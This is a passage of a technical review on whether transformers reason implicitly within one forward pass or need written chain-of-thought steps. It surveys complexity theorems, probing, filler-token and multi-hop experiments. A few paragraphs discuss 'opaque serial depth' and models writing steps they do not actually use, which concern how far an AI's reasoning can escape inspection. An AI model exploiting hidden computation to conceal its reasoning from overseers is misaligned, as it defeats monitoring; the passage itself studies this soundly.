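The abstract reports accuracy of up to 95–100%, but that applies to comparison. The model still performed very poorly on composition questions outside its training distribution. Wang and colleagues found the same split with invented facts, and the circuits they found would lead us to expect it. The experiment is only a partial test on real data, because at least 99% of the comparison questions and 98% of the composition questions were generated.

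The mechanism therefore seems to hold for facts with real names, but how much a large pre-trained model uses it depends on quantities that none of these experiments measured, such as the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in a web-scale corpus and how often ordinary text uses each fact as a second hop. The ratio probably varies a great deal between famous and obscure subjects. If large models behave like the small ones, they should combine facts about Barack's wife easily and do much worse with a couple the web rarely mentions.

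## The case that multi-step reasoning needs written steps

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence during one forward pass, because a step that uses the result of an earlier step must happen in a higher layer. A model can therefore run out of layers even if it has stored every fact it needs in the layers where it needs them. A longer input adds more hidden states to each layer but doesn't add layers, so it doesn't raise the limit.

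Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer. A 12-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer runs its layers 101 times, and each run can use what earlier runs produced. If this is why chain of thought helps, the written steps let the network do sequential computation that it can't do in one pass, as well as bringing facts such as Michelle's name into the input.

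### A problem where order matters

Suppose we start with the letters ABCDE and follow a list of instructions for rearranging them. Swapping the first and second letters gives BACDE. Swapping the second and fifth then gives BECDA, and swapping the first and second again gives EBCDA. Reversing the order of the first two instructions changes the final result to AECDB.

A person would keep track by writing down the row after each instruction. A transformer that does the same only has to apply one instruction at a time. If it answers directly, it has to work out the effect of the whole list of instructions in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. Adding a long list of numbers is easier because their order doesn't matter and the network can combine them all at once.

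Mathematicians call the letter problem "composing permutations". In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on it, using new random examples throughout training. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote out the partial results solved the problem.

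Written steps also make training easier, because every step is another correct token to learn from. To rule this out as the reason they help, Li and colleagues trained further models to predict the partial results at earlier positions, without receiving those results as input. These models had the extra training signal but not the extra passes, and still couldn't compose permutations well. On addition modulo 7, where order doesn't matter, even shallow models trained this way did well unless the list was very long.

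### What the theorems prove

Researchers prove limits of this kind by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. In the larger class NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

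Composing permutations of five items is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because a fixed-depth circuit that solved it could be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. These results usually assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the conjecture is right, no such transformer can directly compose permutation lists of every length. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for transformers with fixed precision, as on real hardware. For long enough inputs, these transformers can't determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

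The same limit applies to school mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime. They proved, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, that for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, some problem size is too large for a transformer to answer directly. With written steps, a five-layer transformer of constant width can do the arithmetic by repeatedly performing one operation and copying down the rest of the expression. A four-layer transformer, also using written steps, can solve the equations by eliminating one variable at a time.

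Li and colleagues generalised this to any circuit. A fixed-depth transformer can simulate a circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, one for each gate's output. For each new token, attention fetches the gate's inputs from earlier positions, and the rest of the layer combines them. The proof allows a different set of weights for every input length and stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position. It therefore assumes that the weights contain the full plan for solving the problem.

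The written tokens also have to contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the solution would have been and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model more forward passes but fed no intermediate results back to its bottom layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a chain of a given length adds. Their comparison is with a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. For an input of $n$ tokens and a chain of $t(n)$ tokens, they proved that

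$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing $t(n)$ tokens. Conversely, if a transformer can solve a problem by writing $t(n)$ tokens, a Turing machine can solve it with memory proportional to $t(n)$, plus a small amount to track its position in the input. Together with the standard conjectures and a separate limit on running time, these results imply the following.

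| Tokens written | What a fixed-depth transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, as earlier work had shown |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not enough to tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which covers composing permutations of five items |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

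Very short chains add little because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of logarithmic length (base 2) has about 10 tokens. If each token is 0 or 1, only 1,024 different chains are possible. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a chain of logarithmic length would help.

Their positive results assume an idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects, a position can't attend to itself, and the normalisation in each layer is slightly more flexible than usual. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

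### How far the theorems reach

All of these limits apply to inputs that grow without end while the depth stays fixed, and the theorems don't give the input length at which a particular network would fail. Composing permutations can be done partly in parallel. A network can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,000. If each round needs two or three layers, a network with a few dozen layers could give the answer without written steps. No comparable shortcut is known for some of the other problems that Li and colleagues tested, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

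A question about Barack's wife takes only two lookups, so this theory doesn't imply that a model must write down the result of the first. The same is true of most questions that people answer in a sentence. The theory matters more for long calculations, searches and programs, where the number of dependent steps grows with the size of the problem.

The theorems are also about which weights exist, and training might not find those weights. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover generalisation either. They therefore trained small transformers on a million examples of each task, including expressions with four to six operators and systems of three to five equations. Three-layer models that wrote their steps were almost always right, even though a chain for five equations ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained on the answers alone mostly scored below 60%, even with five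 layers.

The theorem concerns inputs of unbounded length, so depth limits of this kind can't explain why the direct models failed on expressions with only six operators. The failure is better evidence of what models learn easily in training. Written steps were easy to learn even from poor data. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed above 95% when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a corrupted token. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on those with 16 to 18.

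### Variables that never appear together

Written steps can also help with questions that need very little depth. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that chain of thought works because training data are local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France usually doesn't describe the capital's climate. A model learns the links between things that often appear together well, and can then connect things that rarely do by going through the ones in between.

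Suppose that A influences B and B influences C, and that A tells us nothing more about C once we know B. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and that C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. Then C is true 73% of the time when A is true (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model trained on examples of A with B and of B with C has enough information to calculate this 73%, even if A and C never appeared together in its training data.

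Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data show only adjacent pairs. Their proof concerns the predictor that minimizes a loss with a slight pull towards uniform guesses. For two variables that never appear together in training, this predictor gives every value the same probability, which would be 50% in the example. Its estimates are closer to the true probabilities when it goes through the intermediate variables.

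The proof is nearly circular, because what this ideal predictor learns about one pair never affects its guess about another. But a real network shares its weights across all pairs, and the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained learned to combine facts in ways that were missing from their training data.

To see what a real network does, Prystawski and colleagues trained transformers on data generated by Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show direct influences and a table gives the probabilities for each variable. Each of the ten nets had 100 variables, each set to 0 or 1, and produced a million training samples. Each sample listed only some of the variables close to a randomly chosen one, in random order, as lines such as "X42=1". The researchers also picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not adjacent, and never put both variables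 of a pair in the same sample.

They then gave the model the value of one member of a pair and measured how well it estimated the probability of the other. They compared three ways of getting the estimate:

- In direct prediction, the model gave the probability of the target straight away.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers told the model which intermediate variables to go through, and it filled in their values.
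- In free generation, the model chose the intermediate variables itself and kept writing until it reached the target.

Writing intermediate variables made the model's estimates more accurate only when the training data were local, and variables the model chose itself helped about as much as the ideal ones. A model that trained on local data and chose its own variables also needed much less training than one trained on samples that showed every variable. The experiment used strongly related pairs because, for weakly related ones, a model can do nearly as well by ignoring the given value and stating how common the target is overall.

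This explanation shares a lot with the case for implicit reasoning. Because local text contains few inferred facts, it is also hard for a model to learn to combine facts internally. Written steps still let the model use the separate facts, without changing how it stores them.

### Arithmetic that works only in order

Memorization is hard to rule out with factual questions. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic instead in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. Earlier work, including a study of knowledge manipulation by Allen-Zhu and Li, had led them to regard implicit reasoning as weaker than explicit reasoning, and they wanted to know why.

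Researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b", where the model had to give the value of c without writing out any steps. The problems had one to five steps of addition and subtraction, modulo 23. When the equations always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of the same lengths. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, which were longer than any it had seen in training.

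This model did calculate step by step. Lin and colleagues replaced hidden states, much as in causal tracing, and found that the model stored each intermediate result at the end of its equation, then used it in higher layers to solve the next equation. When the researchers prevented tokens from attending more than six tokens back, the length of one equation, the model could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could attend slightly further back, to the previous result.

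When the same architecture was trained on problems that listed their equations in random order, its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, even if the test problems were in the right order. The model solved at least 90% of the five-step problems in which no equation subtracted a variable, but only 9% to 20% of those in which one did, and at most 5% of those in which two or more did.

In the example above, c is 9, and a model can find it by adding the numbers with their signs, 6+2−3+4. The order of the equations doesn't matter, and the model never has to work out b. But if the middle equation is "b=3-a", the signs of the 6 and the 2 both flip and the answer becomes −1, or 22 modulo 23. The shortcut then gives the wrong result. In the training data, a quarter of the equations after the first subtracted a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems had no such equation. These easy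 cases account for most of the 40%.

Lin and colleagues found similar errors in four large models from 2024, which they told to answer without writing out steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It was more accurate on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The shortcut label also applies to the model trained on ordered equations, because that model could always use the latest result and never had to look up which variable an equation referred to. But the model calculated and reused intermediate results, which is implicit reasoning in the ordinary sense of the term, even though it lacked the skill of finding the right premise.

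### Looking for the intermediate results

If a model solves a five-step problem without writing anything, we can check whether its hidden states contain the intermediate results. Yu (2024) did this in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* by applying probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a value from a hidden state, to every layer at the last token of the problem. Yu tested two models. He told Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba, to answer directly. The other was a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral that earlier researchers had trained to work without written steps by gradually removing them.

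In Qwen, the probes found the starting value and the final answer but hardly any of the results in between. In the Mistral model, each result appeared in a higher layer than the one before, as we would expect if the model calculated step by step. The calculation moved to higher layers when problems had more steps, and on five-step problems the model ran out of its 32 layers before it could finish.

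Yu then reversed the order of the equations or divided every number by ten, which changed how the problems looked without making them harder for a person.

| Model and number of steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 3 steps | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, 5 steps | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, 3 steps | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, 5 steps | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

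With written steps, even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got nearly all of the problems right in every format.

Yu suggests that Qwen relied on experience to guess the answers. Lin and colleagues' findings offer a better explanation. Yu's example problem never subtracts a variable. It starts from E=8, then subtracts 5, adds 2, adds 5 and subtracts 1. A model can add these signed numbers in parallel, so it could reach the answer, 9, without forming the intermediate results that the probes were meant to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the equations wouldn't affect a simple sum, yet it lowered Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems by 50 percentage points.

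The missing intermediate results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Yu probed only the last token. Lin and colleagues' GPT-2 model stored its intermediate results at the end of each equation, and Qwen may also have stored them in places that Yu's probes didn't cover.

### What training on written steps changes

The experiments described so far mostly compare finished models, while Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, followed models as they learned. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on invented facts about 1,000 entities, either with answers alone or with written steps followed by the answer. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models saw every atomic fact, but a tenth of the entities never appeared in a training question that required reasoning. The table gives accuracy on questions about those entities after up to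 200,000 training steps.

| Task | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three values | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities by value | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four entities by value | 83% | 4% |
| Follow two relations in sequence | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Both kinds of model got every question about the other entities right. Written steps made the biggest difference when one lookup depended on another, as the two-copy account predicts. On that task, the model began to generalise strongly within 3,000 training steps. For comparing values, written steps added only five percentage points.

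Written steps didn't help the model find an entity that meets two conditions. It could usually list the candidates for each condition correctly, but then failed to pick the one on both lists. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to a computational limit, noting that the task takes more operations than the others. But checking whether a name is on two written lists takes very little sequential computation, and a fixed-depth transformer could in principle do it in parallel. It is more likely that the model didn't learn to compare the lists, although the researchers tried several formats for the steps and none worked.

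To describe the speed of learning, they fitted accuracy after $t$ training steps with a logistic curve:

$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{L}{1 + \exp\left(-k_{\text{fit}}\,(\log_{10} t - \log_{10} t_0)\right)}$$

Here $L$ is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, $t_0$ is the training step at which it gets halfway there, and $k_{\text{fit}}$ is its steepness. For sorting three entities with written steps, the halfway point fell from 86,000 to 55,000 training steps when the ratio of reasoning questions to atomic facts rose from 3.6 to 12.6. For five entities, it was 118,000 at the higher ratio and 200,000 at the lower. Training stopped at 200,000 steps, so the fitted $L$ of 74% for five entities at the lower ratio is an extrapolation.

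Pengmei and colleagues compare written steps to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering its energy barrier. Their curves fit the data well, but they describe when learning happens without identifying a mechanism.

Partway through training, the models often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. This mismatch was more common and lasted longer on harder problems, but it later disappeared. While it lasted, the models must have reached some answers without following the steps they wrote, so writing steps doesn't prove that a model uses them.

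### Which failures better training could fix

A defender of implicit reasoning can reply that many of these models had the wrong data or too little training. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues well, since their model learned to calculate internally when the equations came in a consistent order. They also tried increasing the amount of shuffled data, but the errors remained, so more data alone isn't enough. The order in which problems appear in training may matter more. Starting with shorter questions greatly reduced the data that Yao and colleagues needed for four-hop questions, and a similar curriculum might help with shuffled arithmetic, though this is a guess.

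Training length could explain some of the results in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. Its models trained for 200,000 steps, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' main model needed to generalise on composition. The sorting model that scored 18% might have improved with more training. But the 0% score on following two relations matches an out-of-distribution failure that longer training didn't fix in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They traced that failure to facts missing from the model's upper layers.

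Training also affects how much a model can do with its layers. Yu's 32-layer model ran out of layers on five-step problems, while the 12-layer GPT-2 of Lin and colleagues solved nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Earlier researchers had trained the larger model on grade-school math word problems, but Yu tested it on bare equations. The GPT-2 model was trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. The five-step limit therefore came from the larger model's training, and a transformer of that depth can do much more.

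## How much current models work out without writing it down

The small transformers in the last two sections each learned one kind of task from invented data. Commercial language models have more layers and were trained on trillions of words, in which the same facts appear in many different roles. They may therefore be able to do things in a single forward pass that the small models never learned to do.

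To measure this, researchers have to keep a model from writing any steps. They usually turn off its reasoning mode, show it a few example questions with only the final answers, and start its reply with "Answer:" so that the answer has to come next. Some companies don't let users start the reply, so their models' scores are less certain.

### Two facts in one pass

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested ordinary pre-trained models on what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and, for each, names another person born in the same year. The model then has to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, did not reliably do better. The transformers among them reached about 50%, but most of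 that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

The two-copy account can't explain this failure, because all the facts were in the prompt, where attention can in principle retrieve them at any layer. The models apparently had not learned to follow one link and then use the result.

Much larger models do better. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two of them on questions such as which letter the capital of the Indian state of Haryana ends with. The model has to find Chandigarh and then its last letter without writing the name. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, got 61% of such questions right, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with a trillion, got 69%. Few web pages would mention the last letter of Chandigarh alongside Haryana, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of these answers.

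*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out memorization more strictly by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The two-copy account would explain this if the real fact comes second, because that fact may already have appeared as a second hop in ordinary text.

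An experiment by Biran and colleagues, which Brauer and colleagues cite, supports this more directly. When a model got a two-hop question wrong, the experimenters copied a hidden state from a late layer back into an early one. This gave the model another chance to look up the next fact in its lower layers, and it corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also reviews studies in which large models found the bridge entity but their higher layers often did not use it. Large models therefore seem to share the weakness of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in small transformers.

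Combining three facts is much harder than combining two. Brauer and colleagues also cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering without writing out its reasoning, got only 18% of three-hop questions right.

### Arithmetic without written working

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models two sets of 1,000 arithmetic problems. Problems in the first set have five to seven nested operations, and those in the second multiply two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten example problems with answers but no written steps. In a second run, they inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer as filler tokens, which are the same for every question and carry no information about it. The table gives accuracy for nine of the models.

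| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
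| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Every model except GPT-5.5 did better at four-digit multiplication than at nested expressions, some by a huge margin, even though the multiplication looks harder to a person. Its sixteen single-digit products don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them in parallel and then add them up. In a nested expression, some operations have to wait for the result of another. The theorems in the previous section don't cover problems this small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from them.

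GPT-5.5's result is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to do seven operations in one pass, but GPT-5.2 scored only 23.2%. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't write the start of the reply for three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6), and they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. They advise against using the table to rank models. The other scores show no steady trend. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic, but GLM-5 did no better than GLM-4.7, which scored 12.4%.

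On ordinary benchmarks, the benefit of writing steps also seems to depend on how sequential the task is. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared models that could write out their steps with the same models limited to 32 tokens. The limited models still scored 68–95% on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, which the paper places in TC⁰. Across 15 data points, the gain from written steps rose with the depth of computation that the paper assigned to each benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This evidence is suggestive at best, because assigning a depth to an exam is a matter of judgement, and a model can fit a short calculation into 32 tokens. As the paper notes, the limit doesn't enforce a single forward pass.

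### How many steps fit

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured the number of steps more directly by having models find paths through networks of linked points. Changing the network changes how many steps a model has to plan before it answers. Training gave the models only the correct final answers, so they had to discover a method themselves. Tiny transformers discovered methods with up to three hidden steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only examples in its prompt.

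Seven steps is few for a model so much larger than the tiny transformers. In training, the models struggled to discover the method from final answers alone. They had enough layers to go further, because a method learned on problems of up to five steps then worked on problems of up to eight. Xu suggests that models may need to be taught longer plans explicitly or to write them out.

The number of layers limits how much a model can work out without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. The paper calculates upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. It also finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, probably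 have less opaque serial depth than models that use all their weights. After training, a model may still fall well short of its upper bound.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some changes to the prompt improve direct answers without giving the model new information. The simplest is to repeat the whole prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models in February and March 2025, using seven benchmarks, three of them in two layouts. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance would have produced significant drops in accuracy as well as gains.

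Repetition helps because a transformer reads in one direction. It processes the first copy of a list before it reaches the question, but by the second copy it has already read the question once. The effect was largest on a task designed to show it, naming the 25th person in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned in writing, repetition made almost no difference: it won five comparisons, lost one and tied 22. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often begin by restating the question anyway.

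They also padded the prompt with periods to the same length, which didn't help. A row of dots hadn't helped in the early experiment by Wei and colleagues either. But Brauer and colleagues found large gains from dots and counting sequences on short questions. These are their results, each with the best or nearly the best filler length.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add to it | DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 72% |
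| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter in an unstated name | DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter in an unstated name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek-V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Both teams tested a version of DeepSeek-V3, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement. Brauer and colleagues used much shorter questions, and their prompts included five solved examples with filler. A long exam question already has many positions at which the model can compute, so extra ones may add little. The prompt with periods also included an instruction to ignore them, and it had no examples showing how an answer follows from filler.

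Adding filler to the input doubled DeepSeek-V3's score on equations that have to be solved in order, even though a longer input can't add depth to the model's computation. For example, to solve "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", the model must go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and then 164.

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens and found these values even in the runs without filler. The early values appeared in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, all at the position just before the reply. With filler, the values appeared in the same order up the layers but were spread over the filler positions. The model seems to run the same chain of steps in both cases, with more room for each step when there is filler.

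Being able to read a value doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values (81 in the example) and transplanted the stored states at the filler positions from one problem into the other. On average, the other problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th among the possible next tokens. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%. So the model uses these states, but not exclusively, probably because it can still read the question directly.

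This is good evidence against the view that large models only guess or take shortcuts when they answer directly. Yu found hardly any intermediate results in Qwen2.5, but DeepSeek-V3 goes through them in order. These equations also include multiplications, which rules out the shortcut Lin and colleagues described, in which a model just adds up the visible numbers with their signs. When DeepSeek-V3 failed to add two recalled numbers, both numbers were usually still readable, and only the sum was missing.

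Some of the gain from filler does not come from extra reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. On multiplication without examples, some of the gain remained even when they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it. The filler positions could not have computed anything about the question in that case, so the remaining gain must have another cause, perhaps a change in where the model attended.

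The effect of filler also varies with the task. Filler raised Kimi K2.5's score from 31% to 46% on Brauer and colleagues' equations but had no effect on its nested arithmetic. The largest gain in the arithmetic table, 30 points for Opus 4.6, is doubtful because the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 13 points and Opus 4.6 is one of the models whose replies the researchers couldn't start. Even where filler helps, Baherwani and colleagues describe the benefit as small compared with that of written steps on the same problems.

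### What the model knows before it writes

Models that write steps might still work out the answer first and then write a chain that leads to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think*, tested this with problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". The models solved nearly all of these when they wrote out the steps. The researchers trained a probe at every token and layer to read each variable's value from the hidden state. They counted a value as settled once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy.

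Qwen2.5-7B had worked out B as soon as it read B's equation, before the chain began. A takes two steps, and the best probe before the chain got it right only 55% of the time. Probes could read A reliably only after the model had written that B is 5. In a problem with a three-step variable, the best probe before the chain got that variable right 25% of the time. Other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters behaved similarly, although the 3-billion one hadn't quite worked out B before the chain. The models also solved one-step equations that the question didn't need, so they seem to compute whatever is easy as they read.

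The next experiment tested whether the final answer depends on these early results. In the problem "A=1+B, B=2+4", the correct values are 6 for B and 7 for A. The researchers replaced the hidden states at B's equation with those from a problem in which B is 5. The model then wrote that B is 5 and answered 6. This kind of replacement changed the answer in all 2,000 test problems. But when the researchers made the same replacement and forced the model's written steps to match the original ones, with B as 6, the model always answered 7.

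On these problems, the hidden value therefore determines what the model writes, and the model then takes its answer from the written text. The models weren't trained as reasoning models and the chains had a fixed format, so this doesn't show that an answer reached through a long chain of thought depends on every line.

### Cutting the chain short

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked at longer solutions. They took three Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had them solve grade-school and AIME problems in 11 languages. Then they cut off each solution at various points and made the model answer at once. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model sees the first fraction $r$ of its solution, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct cases in which the answer was already on the page, their latent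 reasoning score is

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

The score is high when a model can often give the right answer well before the answer appears in its written reasoning. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on grade-school problems and 0.06 on AIME problems. In Swahili, its grade-school score fell to 0.30. The problems were the same in every language, so the gap between English and Swahili suggests that implicit reasoning depends on how much text in a language the model was trained on.

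The grade-school results don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Suppose a solution works out that six boxes hold 24 eggs and then adds another five. A model cut off after the first step can answer 29 before that number appears in its written reasoning. This is scored as latent reasoning, even though the 24 was already written down. A fairer test allows no written steps, and under that condition the model solved only about a fifth of the grade-school problems in the languages it knew best.

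In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, taken from different stages of training, before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. Before a model wrote anything, they used a probe on its hidden state to predict whether a proposed answer was right, or which of several answers was. On a true-or-false version of MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe was right 65% of the time for the base model, compared with 50% for guessing. Later training, such as reinforcement learning or imitating a reasoning model, added at most 11 points to this accuracy, but up to 49 points to the accuracy of the answers the models gave after writing out their reasoning.

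Later training therefore mostly improved the answers the models reached by writing, and did little to improve what a probe could detect in their initial hidden state. The probe only had to recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one, so the comparison if anything overstates how much the models had worked out before writing. Zhang and colleagues then varied the written text and found that its content drove most of the change in the hidden state during reasoning. Extra computation without that content wasn't enough. This fits the modest gains from filler, although filler helped mainly in models far larger than theirs.

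### How layers and written steps share the work

Every written step is the result of a small implicit inference. When a model writes that Michelle was born in 1964, the year isn't in the preceding text, so the layers have to retrieve it during one forward pass. When it writes "B=5", its layers have added 2 and 3. A chain of thought divides a problem into pieces small enough for the layers to solve, and passes the result of each piece to the next.

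Models could write down fewer intermediate results than they usually do. A model that can do seven dependent steps in one pass could get through a 70-step calculation by writing ten intermediate results. But reliability falls quickly as the model does more steps between written results. Suppose a model gets a single step right 99% of the time and a jump of two steps right 60% of the time, and that its errors are independent. On a 20-step problem, it will succeed 82% of the time if it writes every step (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), but only 0.6% of the time if it writes every second step, because it then has to make ten jumps (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). (These rates are made up, but direct accuracy on two-hop questions is often around 60%.) Writing small steps is therefore more reliable even when the model is capable of larger ones, though a long chain of thought can also contain tokens that don't help.

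The case for written steps is therefore strong for long calculations, which current models rarely manage in one pass. But the transplant experiments on DeepSeek-V3 contradict the broader claim that implicit reasoning is only a set of shortcuts.

The case for implicit reasoning is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest, at least for models that are allowed to write. Such a model still depends on its layers for every step, and writing won't help if it never learned Michelle's birth year. But writing can let it use facts that its upper layers can't reach. It may still answer a quick question directly and get it wrong because it never wrote down the intermediate name.

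## Attempts to change the default

Models answer directly by default largely because direct prediction takes little compute to train. Some researchers regard this as a choice of method and have tried alternatives. One approach trains the model to generate reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Another trains it with written steps and then removes them. A third redesigns the network so that a single pass can perform more steps in sequence.

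### Rewarding thoughts that improve a prediction

Work on thinking during pre-training goes back to Quiet-STaR, which trains a model to generate hidden thoughts. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes the training as reinforcement learning that rewards thoughts for lowering the cross-entropy of the tokens that follow. The reward comes from the text itself, so the method needs no questions with known answers and can use any web page.

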